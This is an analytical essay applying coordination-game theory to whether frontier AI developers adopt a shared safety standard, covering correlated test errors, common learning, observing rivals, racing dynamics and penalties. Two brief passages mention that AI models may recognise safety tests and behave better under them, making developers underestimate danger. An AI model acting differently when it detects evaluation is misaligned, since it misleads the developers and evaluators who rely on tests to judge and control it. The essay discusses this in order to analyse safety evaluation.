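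Fixed payments matter mainly because they make it more dangerous for a developer to adopt a standard alone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own obligations remain. The company already seems to be under some financial pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it made an operating loss in the third quarter despite $17 billion in revenue. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. That margin might not be enough if a standard delayed its products and customers went to a rival that had not adopted it.

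If all the main developers adopted the standard together, customers would have fewer places to go. Suppose the risk of losing customers lowers a lone adopter's payoff from 0.6 to 0.4, while joint adoption still yields 1.6. At even odds of joint adoption, the average payoff from adopting falls from 1.1 to 1.0, the same as the payoff from staying. Large fixed commitments can therefore stop a standard from being risk-dominant even if they don't reduce the payoff from joint adoption.

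## When developers' evidence shares the same sources

The theorem on slow learning assumes that developers' errors are unrelated, but AI developers rely on many of the same evaluators, benchmarks and testing methods. If developers make the same mistakes, they may all settle on a wrong estimate of θ. They may also become sure of one another's estimates long before they are sure of θ, which can keep a standard from spreading.

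### Where the proof needs independence

Koh and colleagues use the independence of developers' errors when they derive the law of the threshold. Suppose a developer's estimate of θ has a standard deviation of 0.3, and its rivals' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.4 one period ago. If the errors are independent, the developer adds the two variances, 0.09 and 0.16, and takes the square root, so its prediction of a rival's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. If its rivals tend to make the same errors, 0.5 overstates its uncertainty, because when its own estimate is too high, theirs probably are too.

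The proof also needs developers' errors to be independent to get from thresholds to adoption. In a large population, independent errors cancel out, so the share of developers above the threshold depends only on θ, but shared errors remain however many developers there are.

There are only a few frontier developers, while Koh and colleagues' main model has a large population. In an appendix, they replace that population with a finite number of players who still look only at their current payoffs, and the thresholds stay the same. This is because a developer needs to know only the average chance that its rivals adopted, which doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. Other appendices allow for shorter delays, noisy signals of past adoption and different payoffs, but none allows for errors that players share.

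### Why developers make the same mistakes

Developers' evidence shares sources partly because the same outside evaluators test their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies also give independent evaluators offices and badges, as Amodei proposed, a few groups could examine most of the leading models. An evaluator that misjudges how dangerous a capability is would then mislead several developers at once.

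Developers also use the same benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. If high scores poorly predict whether a model could help someone make a weapon, both companies will misjudge the danger in the same direction. In 2025 they ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, so each company's methods now influence what the other believes.

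Two developers that each use their own AI model to grade tests for dangerous behaviour may overlook the same things, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

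Models may also detect that they are being tested. If they behave better when they do, every developer's tests will make its models look safer than they are, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

None of these findings measures the correlation between two developers' estimates of θ, so the numbers below are only illustrative. But the findings suggest that some shared errors last much longer than others. A flawed benchmark affects results for as long as developers use it, while a mistake in a report on one model may affect only one period.

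### An error that every developer keeps

Suppose every reading equals θ plus a shared error z plus the developer's own error. z is the same for all developers in all periods and is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. As tests accumulate, the developers' own errors average out but z doesn't, so they learn θ + z rather than θ. If τ = 0.2, the precision of a developer's estimate of θ cannot exceed 25, however many tests it runs.

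The law of the threshold doesn't change. A developer's best estimate of θ is still the average of its readings, because z is as likely to be positive as negative. Its uncertainty about its rivals' estimates also doesn't change, because their readings contain the same z. Slow learning therefore leads everyone to the action that is risk-dominant at θ + z. This calculation follows exactly from Koh and colleagues' model, in which developers start with no view about θ, though it isn't one of their results. It holds even if developers know they probably share an error, because they don't know its direction.

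With c = 1 and θ = 0.6, adopting is risk-dominant by a margin of 0.1. Developers wrongly stay with existing practice if z is below −0.1. If τ = 0.2, this happens with probability Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. The table gives this probability for other values.

| Standard deviation of the shared error (τ) | θ is 0.1 above the risk-dominance threshold | θ is 0.3 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | almost 0% |
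| 0.1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 27% |

The mistake may be hard to predict from early adoption. Suppose θ = 0.6 and z = −0.15, so that developers gradually learn a value of 0.45. If λ₀ = 0.2 and each test has a standard deviation of 1, adoption rises to 36% in the first period and 45% in the third, then falls to 31% by period 100 and 6% by period 1,000. Adoption rises at first because noisy readings put many developers above the threshold. As their estimates converge on 0.45, nearly all of them drop the standard.

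If each developer instead had its own lasting error, independent of the others' but with the same standard deviation of 0.2, about 69% of developers would end up following the standard at θ = 0.6. When the error is shared, there is a 69% chance that all of them do and a 31% chance that none do.

Developers would prefer a shared error because it makes them more likely to choose the same action. Their average payoff is about 1.41 with a shared error and 1.20 with unrelated ones. The public might well prefer unrelated errors, because with five developers, the chance that none of them follows the standard is about 0.3% if their errors are unrelated and 31% if they share one.

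Shared errors harm developers less when they exaggerate the danger than when they understate it. If θ = 0.4 and z = 0.15, developers learn a value of 0.55 and all adopt. They are wrong about which action is risk-dominant, but each gets 1.4 instead of 1. If θ = 0.6 and z = −0.15, they all stay, and each gets 1 instead of 1.6.

Errors that understate the danger may also last longer. Real companies, unlike those in the model, have some idea of their own payoffs. Developers that adopted the standard because of an exaggerated danger would notice that they were getting 1.4 instead of the 1.55 they expected. Developers that stay get 1 whatever θ is, so they can't tell from their payoffs that they have underestimated it. Safety tests would lead to this more persistent error if AI models behave better when they recognise a test.

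### When developers have different blind spots

Developers may also differ in what they are unable to learn. In *Common Identification and Common Learning*, Cripps (2024) works out what a group can come close to commonly knowing when its members' evidence can't distinguish between some possibilities. The model has finitely many possibilities and signals, and any pair of signals that two members might receive can occur under every possibility.

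Suppose that frontier models are safe, dangerous only through hacking, dangerous only through biology, or dangerous in both ways. Developer A's tests can't distinguish safe models from those dangerous only through hacking, and Developer B's can't distinguish safe models from those dangerous only through biology. Both developers can recognise models that are dangerous in both ways.

If the models are dangerous only through hacking, B eventually learns exactly that, while A can't rule out that they are safe. The two developers come to know in common only that the models aren't dangerous in both ways. This is less than either knows alone, and it leaves open that the models are safe.

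This problem doesn't arise when all developers have the same blind spot. No amount of testing can distinguish θ = 0.6 with z = −0.15 from θ = 0.45 with no shared error, but every developer knows that its rivals face the same limitation. Cripps's result doesn't directly cover this case, because θ can take any value. The comparison suggests that developers will agree more easily when their tests share the same flaws than when the flaws differ, although what they agree on may be wrong.

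### Errors that developers share for only one period

Now suppose that part of each period's error is common to all developers but new every period. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two developers' errors in the same period. The common part averages out over time, so each developer learns θ as fast as before, but developers disagree less while they are learning. The standard deviation of the difference between two developers' estimates is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

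We can estimate the effect on adoption by multiplying the spread in the law of the threshold by √(1 − ρ). This is a heuristic, not a theorem. With correlated errors, a developer's best guess of a rival's previous estimate is

(1 − ρ) × its own current estimate + ρ × its own previous estimate.

A developer's choice therefore depends on its past estimates as well as its current one. Suppose two developers both have an estimate of 0.6 now, but a period ago the first had an estimate of 0.5 and the second had 0.7. The second has more reason to believe that its rivals were optimistic, so it may adopt the standard when the first does not, and no single threshold for the current estimate describes both choices.

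The heuristic becomes more accurate over time, because each new test changes a developer's average less and less. It is least reliable when ρ is close to 1, because a developer can then learn the most about its rivals from its own past estimates.

If developers run one equally accurate test per period and ρ stays fixed below 1, the spread still shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. This is slow enough for the threshold to reach c − 1/2, so we should expect the same long-run outcome as with independent errors, but later. The table shows the adjusted law for tests with a standard deviation of 0.1, with c = 1, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2.

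| Correlation between developers' errors (ρ) | Period in which the threshold falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 34 |
| 0.99 | about 250 |

Correlation causes long delays only if tests are accurate or the correlation is extreme. A standard deviation of 1 is probably closer to the evidence about frontier AI, and with that value, a correlation of 0.99 delays the fall to 0.6 by only five periods, from period 2 to period 7.

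If ρ = 1, all developers get identical readings, so each knows exactly what the others believed and did. If nobody adopted the standard in the previous period, they adopt it only if their shared estimate reaches 1. If everybody adopted it, they continue unless the estimate falls below 0. With accurate tests, the starting point therefore persists, as it does when developers know θ from the start.

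When tests are noisy, the first reading may matter more than the starting point. If the reading has a standard deviation of 1, there is a 42% chance that it exceeds 0.8 and every developer adopts the standard immediately. They would then drop it only if later readings brought the common estimate below 0. Developers that get all their evidence from one source could therefore end up with or without the standard mainly because of luck in their first round of tests.

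### Agreement matters as well as accuracy

A lasting shared error prevents developers from learning θ, but the threshold moves exactly as it would without the error. When developers share errors that last only one period each, they learn θ as fast as they would with independent errors, but the threshold moves more slowly. The speed of the threshold therefore depends on how fast developers' estimates converge on one another, not on how fast they converge on θ. Precision is the right measure in Koh and colleagues' theorem because, with independent errors, estimates converge on one another and on θ at the same rate.

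This suggests that slow learners could behave like fast ones if they came to rely more and more on the same sources. They could quickly become sure of one another's views while still learning slowly about the danger. A standard with few followers might then fail to spread even if it was risk-dominant. This is a conjecture, but Koh and colleagues make a related point when they compare fast private learning with public signals. Both bring players close to common knowledge of θ and of what the others are doing, so they can coordinate on the action that is not risk-dominant.

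### When private evidence becomes common knowledge

Private evidence rarely produces exact common knowledge, so economists use a weaker idea. A fact is common 95%-belief if everyone is at least 95% sure of it, everyone is at least 95% sure that everyone is this sure, and so on. The same definition works for any other percentage.

An early draft of *Common Learning* (2006), by Martin Cripps, Jeffrey Ely, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, explains why this matters for joint decisions. Two people each gain 1 if they both choose the right action, which depends on an unknown fact. Otherwise, anyone who acted loses a fixed amount. If that loss is 19, acting is worthwhile only for someone at least 95% sure of success. To be that sure, each must be confident about the fact and about the other's confidence, so acting together requires common 95%-belief.

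The published version, *Common Learning* (2008), proves the result mentioned earlier, that private learning leads close to common knowledge if the number of possible signals is finite. The signals must be independent from one period to the next, but the two people's signals can be correlated within a period.

The draft shows why this is easy in the two extreme cases. If all signals are public, everyone has the same beliefs and knows it. If signals are independent between two people, someone who has received unusual signals has no reason to think the other has too, so once they are sure of the truth, they expect the other to be sure as well.

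Partial correlation is harder to handle because unusual signals can badly mislead people about what others have seen. The 2008 proof shows that these mistakes shrink when there are finitely many possible signals. If one person's signals are close to what the truth would produce, that person expects the other's to be even closer. This can fail with infinitely many possible signals, and Cripps and colleagues give an example in which people learn the truth without coming close to common knowledge of it.

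*Common learning with intertemporal dependence* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2013) shows that common learning can also fail when signals depend on earlier signals, even in a very simple way. AI developers' evidence probably has this kind of dependence, because they reuse benchmarks and test new models with old methods.

### How correlation can make coordination harder

Awaya and Krishna (2025) show in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* that having similar evidence can make it harder for people to coordinate.

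In their example, two players choose whether to invest in a project. Investing costs c, and an investor receives 1 only if conditions are good and the other player invests too. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each player gets two private pieces of news before choosing. Each piece is positive with probability 4/5 in good conditions and always negative in bad conditions, so one positive piece proves that conditions are good.

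A player who has received one positive and one negative piece of evidence knows that conditions are good but doesn't know whether the other player knows this.

If the news is independent, the chance that the other player got two negative pieces is 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%. The first player is therefore 96% sure that the other also knows, and both can invest after any positive news as long as c is at most 0.96.

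In the correlated version, each piece of news is just as informative about conditions, but the two players' news tends to match. In good conditions, each round of news has the following probabilities.

| | Other player's news is negative | Other player's news is positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Own news is negative** | 3/25 | 2/25 |
| **Own news is positive** | 2/25 | 18/25 |

The chance that the other player got negative news falls from 20% to 10% in the round where our player got positive news, and rises from 20% to 60% in the round where our player got negative news. The chance that the other player got negative news in both rounds is therefore 10% × 60% = 6%, so our player is only 94% sure that the other knows.

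If c = 0.95, this small difference prevents all investment. A player with one positive piece won't invest, because 94% isn't enough. A player with two positive pieces then knows that another player will invest only if they also have two, and the chance of that is 90% × 90% = 81%. So a player with two won't invest either, even if both players have conclusive evidence that conditions are good.

The project resembles a safety standard that is worthless to a developer who adopts it alone. Suppose a developer gets many reassuring test results and one conclusive, alarming one. If its rivals use similar tests, the reassuring results are evidence that they found nothing alarming. The developer may then hesitate to adopt the standard because it doubts that its rivals know about the danger.

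### Why more evidence favours independence

When each player has only one piece of news, correlation helps in this example. A player with positive news is 90% sure the other has positive news too, compared with 80% if news is independent. As players receive more news, the player with a single positive piece and many negative ones matters most. Correlation makes this player more pessimistic about the other, which makes players with better news more pessimistic too.

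Awaya and Krishna prove this in general for signals that are either good or bad, where good ones are conclusive. With enough signals, there is always a range of confidence levels at which common belief is possible with the less correlated signals but impossible with the more correlated ones. They extend the result to inconclusive signals under stronger conditions.

Applying their example to different costs gives the number of pieces of news each player needs before investment is possible.

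| Cost of investing | Independent news | Correlated news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 11 |

Players with correlated news can eventually invest at any cost below 1. The example is therefore consistent with the 2008 result that common learning always succeeds with finitely many signals. Awaya and Krishna study what happens before then. Correlation can delay coordination considerably if players must be almost certain of each other.

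### Whether correlation matters in the long run

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022), in *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They find that correlation between players hardly matters when the players have a lot of evidence. Their model has finitely many possible facts and signals, and players receive many rounds of signals before they choose. As the rounds accumulate, the chance that players lack common belief in the truth at a given level falls exponentially, at a rate that depends only on how fast the slowest player learns from their own signals.

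In one of the paper's examples, each signal points to the better of two projects with a certain probability. The paper's formula implies that raising this probability from 60% to 70% makes learning more than four times as fast. The correlation between the players' signals does not affect the rate of learning.

Frick and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who wants to help a group coordinate should improve the evidence of its worst-informed member. Giving players information only about one another's signals achieves little once they have enough evidence about the facts. For a safety standard, this would mean improving the tests of the developer that understands the danger least.

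Frick and colleagues' result is compatible with Awaya and Krishna's, though the two appear to conflict. Frick and colleagues fix the required level of confidence and let the evidence grow, while Awaya and Krishna's range of confidence levels shifts towards certainty as evidence grows. Awaya and Krishna also compare signals that are equally informative about the facts, so the signals differ only in correlation. When one set of signals is more informative, that advantage eventually outweighs any difference in correlation.

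Both results concern whether coordination is possible, and players may still fail to coordinate when it is. The results therefore don't predict whether developers will adopt a standard. Frick and colleagues, for example, compare signals by the best equilibrium each allows. Koh and colleagues, by contrast, predict what developers will do from a given starting point.

The two approaches can give conflicting results. If θ can only be 0.4 or −0.5 and developers receive finitely many kinds of signal, Frick and colleagues' result implies that joint adoption is possible at θ = 0.4 with enough evidence, because it is the best outcome and an equilibrium once everyone knows θ. In Koh and colleagues' model, slow learners abandon the standard at θ = 0.4, because θ can take any value and doubts can spread through the values between −0.5 and 0.4.

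Evidence about frontier AI has features of both settings. A test of whether a model can complete a particular attack has a yes-or-no answer, while the commercial value of a safety standard can be any amount. Developers might therefore come to share a belief that a capability is dangerous and still be unsure how much their rivals would gain from the standard.

### Evidence that only some developers share

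Developers may share some evidence with a few rivals and none with the rest. In *Coordination with Local Information* (2016), Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues study a global game in which a signal can reach some players but not others. They find that the game has several equilibria if it contains a group of players who see no signal that anyone outside the group sees, and whose information is nested, so that of any two members, one has seen everything the other has.

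Suppose developer A sees one evaluator's report, B sees that report and a second, and C sees both and a third. If no other developer sees any of these reports, the three developers form such a group. The game then has several equilibria even though no signal is public, so the risk-dominant outcome is no longer the only possible one.

If A and B also run tests and keep the results private, neither has seen everything the other has, so the group no longer meets the second condition. Frontier developers all have private results like these, so exact nesting is unlikely. Dahleh and colleagues also find that the set of equilibria shrinks as information becomes more decentralised. Developers with many separate sources should therefore be more predictable than developers that rely on a few shared reports, but this doesn't make them more likely to adopt a standard.

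Sharing evidence locally also has advantages. De Martí and Milán (2018) point out in *Regime Change in Large Information Networks* that players who exchange signals with their neighbours develop correlated beliefs but also learn from more evidence. Whether sharing signals helps a group coordinate depends partly on who is connected to whom.

Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, ran a laboratory experiment in which group members all wanted the same outcome but shared their noisy evidence only locally within a network. Fewer groups agreed on the correct action when the network was larger, had fewer local connections and distributed the evidence unevenly. In those networks, small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs. A few developers that rely on the same reassuring evaluator could form a similar pocket while the rest of the industry adopts the standard. They would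 probably be harder to persuade than the participants, who had nothing to gain from holding out.

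## How fast developers learn when they watch one another

A developer that runs the same number of independent tests every period learns slowly in the theorem's sense, because its precision grows in proportion to time. But developers see some of what their rivals do and share some of what they find. In Koh and colleagues' model, either can make learning fast, and a standard with few followers may then fail to spread even if it is risk-dominant.

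### When testing speeds up

Private testing alone produces fast learning if the number of tests per period grows faster than in proportion to time. Suppose developers test every month and steadily increase the number of tests, doubling it every year. Their precision eventually grows exponentially, which is faster than the square of time. But for roughly the first 28 months, a 1% increase in elapsed time raises precision by less than 2%, as it does under slow learning.

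The effect on adoption depends on how accurate the tests are. The law of the threshold gives these results for c = 1, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2.

| Standard deviation of each test | Same number of tests every month | Number of tests doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% adopt after five years, eventually everyone | 99% adopt after five years, eventually everyone |
| 0.01 | Half adopt after about 21 years, eventually everyone | Almost nobody at any time |

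When tests are noisy, the threshold gets almost to 0.5 within ten months, so the extra testing only speeds up adoption. The threshold stalls at about 0.69 if tests are accurate. Evidence about frontier AI is probably noisy, so rapidly expanding testing would be more likely to help a risk-dominant standard than to block it, provided the extra tests don't just repeat the flaws of the old ones.

### Watching who adopts

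In the main version of the model, developers never see how many others adopt after the start. In an appendix, Koh and colleagues give each developer its own noisy view of the previous period's adoption share, λ(t−1). The developer sees Φ⁻¹(λ(t−1)) plus an error with standard deviation τ, which here measures the noise in its view of rivals. The function Φ⁻¹ converts shares between 0 and 1 to an unlimited scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

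Adoption carries information about θ because developers adopt only when their own evidence is favourable enough. Suppose θ = 0.6, the first threshold is 0.8 and each test has a standard deviation of 1. Then 42% of developers adopt in the first period, which is −0.2 on the stretched scale. A developer that sees this share can recover θ by multiplying −0.2 by the standard deviation of its rivals' estimates and adding the threshold, which gives −0.2 × 1 + 0.8 = 0.6.

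Noise in the developer's view passes through the same calculation, so the resulting estimate of θ has an error of τ × η(t−1), where η(t−1) is the standard deviation of rivals' estimates one period ago. Its precision is therefore 1/τ² times the precision that each rival had. Adding this to what the developer already knew gives

precision(t) = precision(t−1) × (1 + 1/τ²) + new private precision.

A private test adds a fixed amount to a developer's precision, while watching rivals multiplies it. With a noise level of τ = 2, precision grows exponentially, by at least 25% per period, even though developers see their rivals very poorly. If half of developers had adopted the standard, an error of one standard deviation would make the share look like 98% or 2%. Learning eventually becomes fast at any fixed level of noise, but with τ = 10, watching alone would take about 70 periods to double a developer's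 precision.

In the next table, each developer runs one private test per period and also observes its rivals, with τ = 2. As before, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2.

| Standard deviation of each private test | No view of rivals | Noisy view of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% adopt by period 20, eventually everyone | 97% adopt by period 20, eventually everyone |
| 0.05 | Half adopt by period 17, eventually everyone | Almost nobody at any time |

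In the second row, hardly anyone adopts the standard at first, and watching one another makes developers more certain of that. The threshold stalls at about 0.62, just above θ. The same effect can protect a standard that starts with many followers. If four-fifths of developers follow it at first and θ = 0.4, the threshold stalls at about 0.38 and the standard lasts. It would collapse if developers couldn't see one another.

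In *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, Qi (2022) derives the same multiplication of precision for investors who watch past investment and can each invest only once. Watching helps them coordinate. As in Dasgupta and colleagues' model, a slow start does little harm because investments are permanent.

Qi also finds that if everyone sees the same noisy report of past investment, there can again be several equilibria, however accurate the investors' private information is. An imperfect published tally of which developers follow a standard would be such a report. With a one-period delay in payoffs, the starting point would presumably determine which outcome occurs.

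### How much depends on the form of the signal

Economists use Φ⁻¹ in these models because it keeps the mathematics simple, as Qi acknowledges. The choice makes watching look more informative than it probably is. On the stretched scale, 99.9% and 99.99999% are about as far apart as 50% and 98%. A developer whose view is equally noisy everywhere on this scale can therefore tell one holdout in a thousand from one in ten million about as well as an even split from near-unanimity, even though there are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers.

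Suppose instead that a developer sees the share of developers that have adopted the standard, with an error of 10 percentage points. By a rough calculation, this observation provides about 16 times as much information about θ as each rival had when developers are evenly split, but only about a thousandth of that rival's information when 99.9% have adopted. As developers settle on one action, they learn less from watching one another, and the pace of learning again depends on steady private testing. Because learning speeds up only for a while and is slow in the long run, watching can delay the risk-dominant outcome but can't prevent it.

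Amador and Weill (2006) find a similar pattern in *Learning from Private and Public Observation of Other's Actions*. In their model, people see noisy public and private signals of the population's average action. Under certain conditions, learning is slow at first, then speeds up sharply, then slows again as people approach the truth.

If developers could see the adoption share exactly, they would learn θ at once, because in a large population each share corresponds to only one value of θ. They would then choose based on θ and the share they had just seen. In the example where 42% adopt in the first period, adopting is worth 0.6 + 0.42 = 1.02 in the second, so everyone adopts. If the first tests had a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 2% would adopt at first, so adopting would then be worth 0.62 and the standard would never spread. Noisy first tests help here because they lead many developers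 to overestimate θ and adopt early.

With only a few developers, an exact count is much weaker evidence about θ. Two adopters out of five could easily occur at θ = 0.4 or θ = 0.6. But the count removes each developer's doubt about what its rivals did last period, and that doubt moves the threshold to c − 1/2. Without it, the outcome would depend mainly on the starting point and on luck in the first tests. Developers can easily see whether a rival has signed up to a standard, but they would find it much harder to see whether the rival follows it. Their actual position is therefore somewhere between seeing rivals' choices exactly and not seeing them at all.

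Research on individual actions also suggests that developers might not learn quickly by watching a few rivals. In these models, people try to answer a yes-or-no question and care about others' actions only as evidence. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, study people who act one after another. When the errors in people's private evidence are normally distributed, they learn significantly more slowly from their predecessors' actions than they would from their predecessors' evidence.

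*Rational Groupthink* (2014) considers a group whose members repeatedly see one another's actions. If the errors in their evidence are normally distributed, a group of any size learns at most four times as fast as one person alone, and its members eventually make more mistakes than four people who share their evidence. Members need strong evidence to depart from what the others are doing, so much of their private evidence never affects their actions.

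*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) finds a limit of this kind for networks of any size, even when people look ahead. If actions became too informative, everyone would follow them and ignore their own evidence, so the actions would stop revealing anything new. By analogy, developers that watched a few rivals might gain several times as much evidence, but their precision would still grow slowly, roughly in proportion to time.

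### Pooling evidence

Developers could learn more by sharing their test results. Koh and colleagues consider a large population in which each player meets a random partner every period and the two exchange everything they know. The precision of each player's information doubles with each meeting, so players learn quickly. Like faster testing, this can block a standard with few followers if the first tests are accurate, but is unlikely to if they are noisy.

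Doubling can continue only if developers keep meeting partners whose evidence is new to them. Eight developers could share all their first tests in three well-arranged rounds of meetings. After that, they would have only new tests to exchange. Each would learn up to eight times as fast as it would alone, which is still slow in the theorem's sense.

If developers pooled everything, they would have identical evidence and the theorem would no longer apply. Luck in the first round may then decide the outcome. Suppose five developers pool one test each, with a standard deviation of 1. With θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2, there is a 33% chance that their joint estimate exceeds 0.8 and they all adopt at once, and a 67% chance that none of them does.

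AI developers exchange far less than this. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they would take if a model had certain dangerous capabilities. They also publish system cards, which report test results for a particular model, usually when they release it. Anyone can read these documents, so they act as public information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

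Developers began to cooperate more directly in 2026. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had also proposed a limited antitrust exemption for companies that share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

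Such exchanges could bring developers' estimates of the danger together. But θ also depends on what the standard costs and how much legal and commercial trouble it prevents, which rivals have less reason to discuss. If developers agreed about the danger but learned about these other factors independently, the argument for slow learning would still apply to those factors.

Early publication might also reduce how much developers eventually learn. *Learning from private and public observations of others' actions* finds that when people learn from one another through both private and public channels, more public information at the start leaves them knowing less in the long run. When they learn only through public channels, it leaves them knowing more at all later times. The long-run loss is probably because people who rely on a public report give their own evidence less weight, so others can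 learn less from their actions.

### Hidden models

Transparency has a further benefit when developers can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh show this by adding a delay to their model of two firms that either race or keep pace with safety. A new capability becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and adds to the danger only after a fixed lag, L.

In the intermediate region, where racing and pacing can both be equilibria, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing. Each firm keeps pace with safety as long as everything it has seen suggests that its rival is doing the same. If it sees that its rival has sped up, it races forever. But a firm that speeds up gains a head start before its rival can react. If safety advances at half of the firms' maximum speed and the rival takes six months to react, the head start equals three months of development at full speed, which the rival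 can't recover by racing afterwards.

Developers therefore keep pacing in this region only if the lag is short enough. The limits below come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula. They assume that profits grow at rate α = 2 with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β = 1 with its rival's, that firms discount future profits at rate 3, that safety advances at half of maximum speed, and that the hazard is constant once capability passes the safety threshold.

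| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive at every lag if it is 1 or more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release.

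A firm in this model has a reason to hold back because its rival will see and punish a departure. In the slow-learning model, nobody responds to any single developer, so transparency can't make punishment possible. Seeing rivals only makes developers more certain about how many have adopted the standard. If few have, and private evidence is accurate, their beliefs settle before adoption can spread. An evaluator inside a company could have both effects by revealing a hidden model and showing that the company had not adopted the standard.

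Faster detection can sometimes make restraint harder, even when firms respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each choose when to stop development for good. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, even where immediate detection would rule this out.

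When each firm can detect sooner that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. This matters most when a firm is moderately confident, but not certain, that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Faster detection then reduces the loss from waiting, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

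### Developers large enough to lead

Frontier developers are few and large. Having few developers doesn't change the long-run prediction in Koh and colleagues' model, but luck matters more in the meantime. After ten periods with tests of standard deviation 1 and θ = 0.6, each of five developers has a 62% chance of following the standard, and there is a 28% chance that at most two of them do.

But the players in that model consider only their current payoffs, and a large developer might adopt at a loss so that others will follow. Suppose two developers both know that θ = 0.6 and are both staying with existing practice. One adopts, and the other sees it.

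In the first period, the leader gets 0.6 instead of 1. In the second, the rival adopts because it can get 1.6 by doing so. The leader still gets only 0.6, because its payoff depends on what the rival did a period earlier. From the third period on, both get 1.6. The leader loses 0.4 in each of the first two periods and gains 0.6 in each later one, so it is ahead after four periods if it values future payoffs as much as current ones.

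To allow for impatience, let δ (delta) be the value today of receiving 1 next period, and let k be the number of periods before the leader benefits from its rival's adoption. Comparing the two streams of payoffs shows that leading is worthwhile if

δ^k ≥ c − θ.

With δ = 0.9, a leader that is sure its rival will follow will accept a wait of up to eight periods at θ = 0.6 and up to four at θ = 0.4. Transparency helps because the wait, k, is shorter if rivals notice the leader's adoption sooner.

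Each developer may still wait for the other to go first, because the follower gets 1 in the first period and 1.6 from then on, without ever taking a loss. In a larger group, a single leader might also be too small to matter. If one of five developers adopts the standard, each of the others sees a quarter of its rivals following it. At θ = 0.6, adopting is then worth only 0.85, and a short-sighted developer would stay with existing practice. A leader could bring the others with it if its participation supplied at least 40% of the standard's extra value.

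Fudenberg and Koh prove a stronger result for firms that look ahead and see immediately when a rival stops. In equilibrium, neither firm goes beyond the level of capability at which it would stop if it knew that its rival would advance no further. A firm that reaches this level knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms because the last one still developing would choose to stop, the one before it can count on this, and so on. The argument assumes that stopping is permanent, so rivals would have less reason to follow a developer that could quietly abandon a safety standard.

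Heads of leading developers have described their choice in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

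## How rules and joint commitments change the prediction

In the developers' game, an enforceable agreement could change the share of developers that follow the standard at the start (λ₀) and each developer's payoff from staying with existing practice (c). Which change matters more depends on how fast developers learn.

When developers learn slowly, the effect of a one-time increase in starting adoption fades. Suppose θ = 0.4, c = 1 and each test has a standard deviation of 1. If a joint commitment raises starting adoption from 0.2 to 0.6, 50% of developers follow the standard in period 1 instead of 34%. By period 10, the share is 38% with or without the commitment, and it keeps falling towards zero.

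A lasting penalty on staying lowers the long-run threshold. If staying costs a developer 0.2 in fines or lost contracts, c falls from 1 to 0.8 and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A standard with θ = 0.4 then spreads just as one with θ = 0.6 would without the penalty, reaching 62% of developers by period 10. A reward of 0.2 for adopting would have the same effect by raising θ.

However, the penalty has to stay in force. If lawmakers repeal it after period 10, the threshold rises from 0.30 back to 0.48 within three periods, and adoption drops from 62% to 39%.

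If developers learn very fast, the threshold stays near c − λ₀, so raising starting adoption from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4. At θ = 0.6, everyone then adopts instead of nobody. Koh and colleagues show that a one-off change in costs at the start is equivalent to a change in starting adoption, so a penalty of 0.4 that lasts for one period has the same effect as persuading another 40% of developers to follow the standard.

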